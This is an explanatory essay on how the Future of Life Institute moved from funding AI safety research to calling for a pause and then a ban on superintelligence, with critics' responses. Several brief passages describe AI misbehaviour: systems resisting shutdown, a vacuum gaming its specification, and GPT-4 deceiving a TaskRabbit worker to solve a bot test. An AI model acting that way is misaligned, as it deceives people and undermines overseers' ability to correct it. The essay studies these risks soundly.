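# The Future of Life Institute's Move from AI Safety Grants to Calls for a Pause and a Ban

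## What did the Future of Life Institute do before it called for a pause?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works in the United States and Europe to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. Its chair, Max Tegmark, and its president and chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, are both physicists. FLI makes research grants, lobbies governments and publishes open letters, two of which made it widely known. In the first, in March 2023, it called on AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model and one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the second, in October 2025, it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most or essentially all cognitive tasks.

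FLI's early requests were much milder than a pause. In its first years it held conferences, paid academics to study AI safety and collected signatures for principles that leading laboratory researchers were willing to sign. Yet superintelligence and the loss of human control were on its agenda from the first conference.

### Founding and the Puerto Rico conference

Tegmark, Aguirre, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. They were concerned with new technology in general. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, described an opening panel on 24 May 2014 that covered AI, synthetic biology and personal genetics. Tallinn had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched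 in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reprinted the new institute's mission, which was to support work on "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future".

Within months, AI became FLI's main focus. From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to find research directions that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. About 80 people attended, according to *2015*, FLI's review of that year (Conn, 2015). The guest list and programme, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), show FLI's close ties to the industry at the time. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and senior researchers from Google and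 Microsoft. The guests included Elon Musk, Google's general counsel, and Ilya Sutskever, then a Google researcher and later a co-founder of OpenAI. To encourage candour, the organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from repeating others' remarks without permission.

Musk, Tallinn and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at one three-hour session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is the self-reinforcing progress that would supposedly result from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The printed questions covered likely outcomes, how to contain such a system and how to improve the odds of a good result, but not whether anyone should refrain from building it.

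The conference produced an open letter and a longer research agenda. Conn writes that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand and that nearly everyone present had signed by the end. This is FLI's own judgement of its success, though the signatures are public. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* reports more than 8,000 of them. Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Facebook's Yann LeCun and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The letter, which does not contain the word "superintelligence", called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explained this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

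It does occur in the agenda attached to the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification** is proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- **Validity** is making sure the specification was the right one. A robot vacuum cleaner with orders to collect as much dirt as possible could dump its dirt and collect it again, forever, and satisfy its specification perfectly.
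- **Security** is protection against deliberate manipulation.
- **Control** is the ability of people to correct a system once it is running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" then covered the long-term version of each problem. A capable system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish the task, so the paper recommended research on "corrigible" systems that would not resist. It also proposed research on how an AI might learn human values by watching human behaviour, and how anyone could verify a system that keeps rewriting itself. It recommended studying the intelligence explosion too, but quoted an earlier expert panel that had been mostly sceptical of it.

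Neither the letter nor the agenda contains a proposal to limit the building of AI. Regulation comes up only as something to study, and one suggested test of a good policy is whether it avoids stifling desirable technology. Russell and colleagues also rejected the label "anti-AI", which critics had already attached to them. They justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, where a non-negligible chance of fire is enough to justify a modest premium. That is a good argument for funding research but a weak one for stopping work on AI, which would cost far more than a premium. To justify stopping, a person would have to think the danger likelier or closer than Russell and colleagues were prepared to assume in 2015.

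### Musk's $10 million

The letter soon attracted funding from Elon Musk. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), published on 15 January. He agreed with them and committed $10 million to an FLI research programme. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

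FLI then requested proposals for a first round of grants, offering about $6 million of Musk's gift, and received nearly 300 applications. The fullest account of what followed comes from a second funder, Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Its staff read the applications with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded. FLI also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so any project shorter than three years would leave part of the budget unspent. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which filled the gap. On 1 July 2015, FLI announced 37 winning teams and a total of about $7 million, an average of a little under $200,000 a team.

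The projects varied widely. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions to people. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University studied anomaly detection. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the aim is for a system in unfamiliar surroundings either to keep working well or to recognise that it should not proceed. Benja Fallenstein at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley studied the most speculative subject, how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values.

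Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result of what it called the field's first formal request for proposals, but it complained that FLI, then run entirely by volunteers, had worked to a rushed timetable and overestimated how many excellent proposals it had received. FLI had also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this deterred some strong groups and helped explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight, that under-representation looks like the most serious flaw, because every model FLI later wanted to pause used deep learning.

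In 2015, Open Philanthropy also listed as a risk of the grant that attention to AI safety might lead to "counterproductive regulation". On balance, it expected the research to make bad regulation less likely.

### A ban on one kind of AI

On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, Russell and the Australian AI professor Toby Walsh presented an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines these as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition covers an armed quadcopter that hunts for people matching a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose human pilot makes every targeting decision.

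The signatories argued that AI weapons were feasible within years, and that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, an arms race was almost inevitable. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, the signatories expected them to become cheap and common and to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They therefore wanted action before the race began. They also feared that AI weapons would tarnish their field and set off a public backlash against the rest of it, and they pointed out that chemists and biologists had backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

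The January research agenda had treated the same ban as an open question, including whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for a treaty and whether a treaty could be enforced. The July letter gave a working definition but did not address enforcement. Many of the same people put their names to both, including Russell, Tegmark, Musk and Hassabis, and in less than seven months they had moved from wanting a ban studied to asking for one. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against such weapons, recorded 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people among the early signatories, and FLI's count has since passed 34,000. The timing was partly tactical. United Nations talks on the subject had met in Geneva that April, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the letter should "help move the UN talks along".

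According to FLI's *Our history*, the institute organised 3,700 scientists in support of the 2017 UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and in November 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones that has drawn more than 100 million views. FLI therefore had no objection in principle to prohibiting a technology, but in its early years it did not apply the idea to AI in general.

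### The Asilomar principles

For AI in general, FLI looked for consensus. In January 2017 it brought researchers, executives, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to find out whether the field had a shared vision. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions and drafted principles where the opinions overlapped. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts, added new principles and proposed rival wordings for several principles. Everyone then voted on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

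Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called it "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. Because each principle needed the support of nine in ten attendees, the list was bound to favour statements that required little of anybody, and the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) bears that out. The "race avoidance" principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. "Capability caution" holds that, as there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The principle on recursive self-improvement calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The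 last of the 23 is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation, which assumes that somebody may build it. Even on weapons, the text is softer than the 2015 letter, stating that an arms race "should be avoided" without using the word "ban".

Some signatories were still uneasy. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with capability caution on scientific grounds but disliked that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. Weld was far more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI than about a system that turned on people by itself. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, by contrast, thought AI safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can. Both could sign because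 the principle doesn't say when superhuman AI will arrive.

People at AI laboratories also signed the Asilomar principles. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Hassabis and Jeff Dean of Google among the signatories and reports endorsements from research leaders at OpenAI, Facebook and Apple. The same announcement celebrates the principles' one official endorsement, which FLI described as legislation but was in fact a resolution. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* shows that the California Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August 2018, and that no member of either house voted against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis of a nearly identical resolution five years later, notes that the principles are not legally binding. FLI had acknowledged in 2018 that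 they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". A unanimous vote for a non-binding resolution is weak evidence of influence, though it did put the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in front of a legislature years before most politicians had heard of it.

### Buterin's cryptocurrency

Until 2021, FLI was a small organisation that spent donors' money a few million dollars at a time. That year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave away huge quantities of Shiba Inu, a token that had started as an internet joke. The best-reported gift went to Covid relief in India. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) valued that transfer, which included some other tokens, at about $1.2 billion. Such valuations are shaky because selling the token in bulk tends to sink its price. FLI also received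 a donation, and Buterin expected it to get only $10 million to $25 million for its share, but it got roughly $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...* (2026).

The proceeds were 50 times Musk's gift and about 70 times the whole 2015 grant round. In the same year, FLI opened a $25 million grant programme for reducing existential risks, equal to only a twentieth of the proceeds. The rest could pay for work that a volunteer group relying on one grant at a time could not attempt. FLI now has more than 35 full-time staff.

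The dates suggest that FLI moved into political advocacy gradually, although the MEXC article describes the move as coming after FLI sold the tokens. FLI had been campaigning against autonomous weapons since 2015. In June 2020, a year before Buterin's gift, it published an open letter urging the European Commission to write AI rules that account for future capabilities and to resist industry lobbying. Buterin's money allowed FLI to do much more of this advocacy. In March 2022, Tegmark testified in the European Parliament on how to regulate general-purpose AI, the kind of system that FLI would ask laboratories to stop scaling up a year later.

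## Why did it call for a six-month pause in 2023, and what did critics say?

FLI dated its best-known letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the letter became public about a week later. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign.

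### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, although the institute acknowledged in the FAQ that very few laboratories could train such a system. The pause would cover only training, so companies could keep selling their existing models and researchers could keep studying them.

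FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but it did not explain who would verify it or what evidence a laboratory would have to provide. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, it said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". FLI did not define "quickly" or name a law that a government could use.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would therefore have to meet the standard of proof used for criminal convictions. In a footnote, FLI claimed ample legal precedent for this standard, but its one example, a set of OECD principles, sets a much lower one, requiring only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

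Developers would also work with policymakers on a longer list:

- new regulators for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

FLI admitted in its FAQ that nobody could finish all of that in six months, but it hoped a pause would help channel political will.

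In the letter's second sentence, FLI quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". It then asserted that this was not happening, using an undemanding principle as a standard that the laboratories had failed to meet. FLI similarly cited a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." But FLI was asking for a halt at a fixed level, whereas OpenAI had written about slower growth.

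### FLI's reasons

FLI mainly argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, let machines flood information channels with propaganda, let nonhuman minds replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. It did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make these decisions.

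FLI also believed that the laboratories would welcome a pause but were afraid of losing ground to each other. If every company would rather they all stopped than all raced, but none will stop alone, a public commitment by all of them removes the pressure to continue. This explains why FLI insisted on including every key actor. FLI's silence about verification is therefore a serious gap, because a company that cannot check on its rivals has the same reason to keep training as before.

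The insurance argument of 2015 was too weak to justify a pause, and FLI now relied on a more urgent forecast. It assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task, was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", though it acknowledged that it might be wrong. For readers who thought AGI was hype, FLI also argued in its FAQ that existing systems were dangerous. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out.

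### How powerful is "more powerful than GPT-4"?

The demand depends on the word "powerful", which FLI left undefined. One model may write better code than another but worse poetry, so the word needs a measure. In the FAQ, FLI suggested training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and proposed that a pause could cover runs above "some threshold", but it gave no number.

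The letter could have given a figure for training compute, which is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI kept the figures for GPT-4 secret, but the research group Epoch AI later estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 60 times as many.

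FLI could have set the limit at GPT-4's training compute or at a round number nearby. Round numbers were later used to attach duties to large models, with thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in an American executive order of October 2023. A limit of 10²⁵ would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4 again, while a limit of 10²⁶ would have let a laboratory use almost five times GPT-4's compute during the pause.

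One advantage of compute is that outsiders can check it, at least roughly. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each completing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take almost four months to complete a training run of GPT-4's size, and a cluster that large is hard to hide.

But the compute used to train a model is only a loose measure of its abilities. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, that larger size was no longer the main source of new abilities. Developers were getting more out of existing models by chaining them together and connecting them to other software. Models were also getting smaller. A 4-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA ran on a 2020 laptop with abilities in the same class as GPT-3's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thought that the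 era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that his company would improve them in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). A compute threshold does not account for these changes, and better algorithms weaken it further. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability, a limit fixed at GPT-4's level allows a model that would once have needed twice as much.

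### Who signed, and why

The Decoder counted 1,125 signatories on the first day, including three DeepMind researchers but nobody from OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's count was 27,565 by 5 May and has since reached 31,810. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but not DeepMind's three founders, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference.

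Some of the early signatures were fake. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list before the press embargo lifted. Aguirre replied that FLI had removed both and tightened its vetting, but Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. Other pranksters signed as Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the letter. FLI blamed an early leak on social media, stopped displaying new signatures until it had caught up on checking them, and said it had directly verified the names near the top.

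*Why They're Worried*, a paper by two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), provides the best evidence on the real signatories' motives. The students emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. The respondents were on five continents and ranged from retired academics to chief executives.

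Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong step. Only a few shared FLI's focus on existential risk, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The interviewees signed because they all thought AI development was moving too fast. They hoped to alert regulators and the public or, as the neuroethicist Peter Reiner put it, to give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Most worried about lost jobs. Others named misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies.

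The 37 signatories were self-selected and cannot represent the tens of thousands who signed. But they signed early and were mostly experts, the kind of people whose names gave the letter its authority. Their answers show that signing did not necessarily mean fearing a loss of control to AI or expecting anyone to stop. Some of their views still matched the letter, which also mentions propaganda and jobs.

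Struckman and Kupiec also put the total at over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, well above FLI's own count for early May. They give no source for the number. It may include submissions FLI had not yet vetted, while FLI's published totals seem to cover only accepted names, but that is a guess.

### Present harms and speculative ones

The most awkward criticism came from people whom FLI had cited. The letter's first reference is to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, all four argued that AI is already causing harm through what people and companies do with automated systems, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They supported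 some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarking, but in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote that these "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined minds with "human-competitive intelligence".

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark answered that a citation meant only that the cited authors endorsed that sentence. This answer fails because the sentence is about the risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", the phrase the four rejected. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another cited researcher, had a similar complaint. Her paper was about how present-day AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, also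 cited, stood by the letter.

FLI had a better answer to the charge that it ignored present harms. In the FAQ it called bias, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. It saw no need to choose between addressing present harms and future ones. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) reported that some critics also distrusted FLI because of its association with longtermism, an ethical view centred on humanity's very long-term survival. The FAQ does not mention longtermism.

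Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with FLI that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks, but thought it had picked the wrong version of each. They wrote in AI Snake Oil that propaganda had always been harder to distribute than to produce, and that people trusting chatbots too much was a bigger problem. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. On jobs, they expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, which were already using artists' work without paying for it. On safety, they pointed to assistants that hackers could turn against their users. They also feared that talk of superhuman danger would help companies justify keeping their models secret.

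FLI replied that scientists disagree about AGI and that models were getting more powerful whatever one called them. It did not answer the point about secrecy. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought containment was hopeless for a technology so cheap and widespread. FLI could at least answer that it wanted to stop only the few developers at the frontier, but that would not address smaller models or most of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor listed.

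### Too little, or too much

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that the pause was better than nothing but far too small. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years and that a failed first attempt would kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also proposed a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years as algorithms improved, which addresses one weakness of a fixed threshold. He wanted states to track every advanced chip sold and, as a last resort, to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

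FLI's FAQ contains no reply to Yudkowsky, but FLI and Bengio had already conceded that the work would take longer than six months. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about what to ask for first. "We have to start somewhere," Bengio told a press conference, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

LeCun, who had signed FLI's 2015 letter, opposed even a six-month pause. In an online conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, he called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism". He argued in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* that governments should regulate products but not research, because research is how people learn to make technology safer. He compared the safety debate to designing seatbelts for a car that did not exist. Ng thought a voluntary pause was impractical in such a competitive business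 and called a compulsory one "terrible innovation policy".

FLI had written in the letter that it did not want a pause on AI development in general, and Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about* that this point had been misunderstood. He said the pause was meant to let regulation catch up. LeCun's distinction between research and product development also helps FLI more than he seems to have noticed. Later in the conversation, he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research, and allowed that stopping product development was at least "a question".

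Ng had a sharper objection to FLI's favourite precedent, the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where FLI held its own conference in 2017. Scientists at the 1975 meeting agreed rules for recombinant DNA experiments, some of which they had halted over safety fears. Ng approved of those rules because a new pathogen could escape and no government could call it back. He saw no comparable risk from AI for decades at least, and noted that governments can order companies to switch off their servers. FLI cited the precedent in its FAQ without addressing this difference. Whether the analogy holds depends on whether a future system could resist being switched off, the control problem that Russell and colleagues had set out in their 2015 agenda.

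Altman's criticism was milder. At an MIT event in April he agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) he replied that it was not and would not be "for some time". OpenAI was, however, building additions to GPT-4 that raised other safety issues, and a pause on training larger models would not have covered them. The closest thing to an answer to Altman in FLI's FAQ is a suggested compute threshold, for which it gives no figure.

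### Rivals and stockpiles

A common worry was that China would use the time to catch up. The blog post *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic* asked whether anyone would really trust China, Russia and Saudi Arabia to hold back. FLI answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first point is reasonable, but only for a short pause. FLI expected the real work to take longer, and an extended pause would need China's agreement or a much larger American lead.

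Another objection, familiar among AI safety researchers, is that companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms during a pause. The first training run afterwards might then be far larger than it would otherwise have been, and society would face one big jump instead of several small ones. FLI's FAQ does not answer this objection. FLI's proposal to track large pools of computing power would reveal a stockpile but not shrink it. The jump would probably be modest after six months, so the short duration that Yudkowsky disliked weakens this objection.

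Elon Musk, who signed the letter, was already buying chips for an AI project. Business Insider reported in April that he had acquired thousands of graphics processors. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, he had also registered a company called X.AI in Nevada, with himself as sole director, in a filing dated 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, claimed that Musk and others wanted a pause so they could catch up with OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded and left.

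Tegmark found the accusation "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The Musk Foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Buterin's tokens, however, brought in more than a hundred times as much. Musk had warned about AI since at least his 2015 gift to FLI, so his worry may well have been sincere. But he also stood to gain, because a company with no model yet could have spent the pause building one up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI could not have trained anything stronger.

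## Why did it go on to seek a ban on superintelligence?

No laboratory paused after the letter. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies. He thought many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom", and that "no company can pause alone". He still considered the letter a success because it had made alarm about AI socially acceptable.

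In the same interview, Tegmark called for a pause with no fixed length. He said laboratories should stop making models more powerful until the models could meet agreed safety standards, and he expected that agreeing on those standards would itself cause the pause. The prohibition FLI called for in 2025 also had conditions instead of an end date.

On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up, even as their leaders admitted the dangers in interviews and Senate hearings. He concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside", by lawmakers. In 2023, FLI had wanted governments to step in only if the companies could not arrange a pause themselves, but now it turned to governments first. Most of the measures Aguirre listed came from the 2023 letter, but he emphasized more strongly that AI's benefits do not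 require vastly more powerful systems and that money should go to narrow, controllable ones.

The failure of the pause doesn't show whether Tegmark was right about the executives' private wishes. They may have wanted to stop but not trusted each other, or they may never have wanted to stop. Either way, only someone with power over all of them could make them stop.

### Closing the gates

A year later, FLI's executive director set out a detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), arguing that governments should close the "gates" to AGI as well as to superintelligence. He defined AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans. A self-driving car is autonomous but too narrow to qualify, and a modest personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not intelligent enough. A system with all three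 properties could replace people altogether.

Aguirre expected such systems to concentrate power in a few companies, automate most mental work within a short time and spread the ability to make weapons of mass destruction. He thought states might also go to war to stop a rival from getting one first. Once AI systems matched human researchers at AI research, he thought progress would probably escape human control. He argued that many of these dangers would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably did what people wanted. If he is right, the research that FLI began funding in 2015 might not be enough even if it succeeded completely.

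In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposed four measures:

- **Accounting.** Developers would report the computing used by any model above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- **Caps.** Governments would forbid more than 10²⁷ operations in total, or 10²⁰ a second when a model is running, and could adjust both limits.
- **Liability.** Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove negligence, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. Developers could escape the stricter rules by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
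- **Licensing.** Requirements would rise with a system's abilities, from simple notification to numerical safety guarantees before development starts.

The caps are looser than they look. The limit of 10²⁷ operations is about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so Aguirre would have permitted much larger training runs than the ones FLI wanted to pause in 2023. The speed limit would allow a single system to produce 50 million tokens a second, if its model uses a trillion parameters for each token and so needs roughly 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one. Aguirre meant the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He conceded that they were unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless governments set them quite low, and relied on liability and licensing to prevent it.

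A common objection to a ban is that a developer can move to a country without one. Aguirre answers that only a handful of companies make the specialised AI chips, and that these companies can build in controls, much as phone makers can disable a stolen phone. A chip could report its location, block connections to chips outside an approved list or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Regulators would then need the cooperation of a few large firms instead of having to inspect every computer.

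This is a good answer to the worry about secret projects, but it does not help if a major power refuses to take part. Aguirre wrote that at least China and the United States must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, and that a treaty could then assure each that the other was complying. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which Aguirre (2026) acknowledged in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

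Aguirre also admitted that better algorithms could undermine his caps, or any other compute threshold, and that the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips got faster. He therefore offered the plan as a way to gain time. He wrote that people might later choose to build controllable AGI, after much more research and a worldwide discussion.

Meanwhile, companies would build what Aguirre called "Tool AI" and FLI now calls controllable AI tools. These could be extremely capable as long as they did not combine all three properties, and he expected them to support "an enormous industry" even under the caps. A ban would sacrifice little if such tools can cure diseases and speed up science almost as well as AGI could, but a great deal if the largest benefits need a system that can work on anything without supervision. Aguirre's case would be stronger with an estimate of those lost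 benefits.

### One sentence and two conditions

FLI released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) covered it that evening. FLI's website now dates Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, to 27 March 2026, five months after the launch.

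In the one-sentence statement, signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". FLI left out the six-month limit, the comparison with GPT-4 and the list of policies that had given critics of the 2023 letter so much to attack.

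The statement was short enough that people who disagreed on most other things could sign it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as well as Prince Harry, American evangelical leaders and an AI adviser to the Pope. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. By the end of the month FLI had almost 65,000 signatures, about twice the pause letter's total, according to its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

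Russell, however, wrote in the press release that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it might cause human extinction. FLI used the word "ban" in its newsletter headline, and Tegmark said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it".

Russell has a point, because many ordinary safety rules work like this. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. But a drug company knows which agency to apply to and which trials to run. FLI did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, or what vote or survey would establish public buy-in. Public consent is also not a safety measure, since people could reject a safe superintelligence to protect their jobs. The prohibition would therefore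 work as a ban until somebody creates a procedure for lifting it.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and others similarly complained on X that FLI had not explained how to carry out a moratorium, which they said would be hard to do. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair reply, and Aguirre had already published many details in March. But the signatories endorsed only one sentence, so their signatures don't show that they support his compute caps or any other way of enforcing a moratorium.

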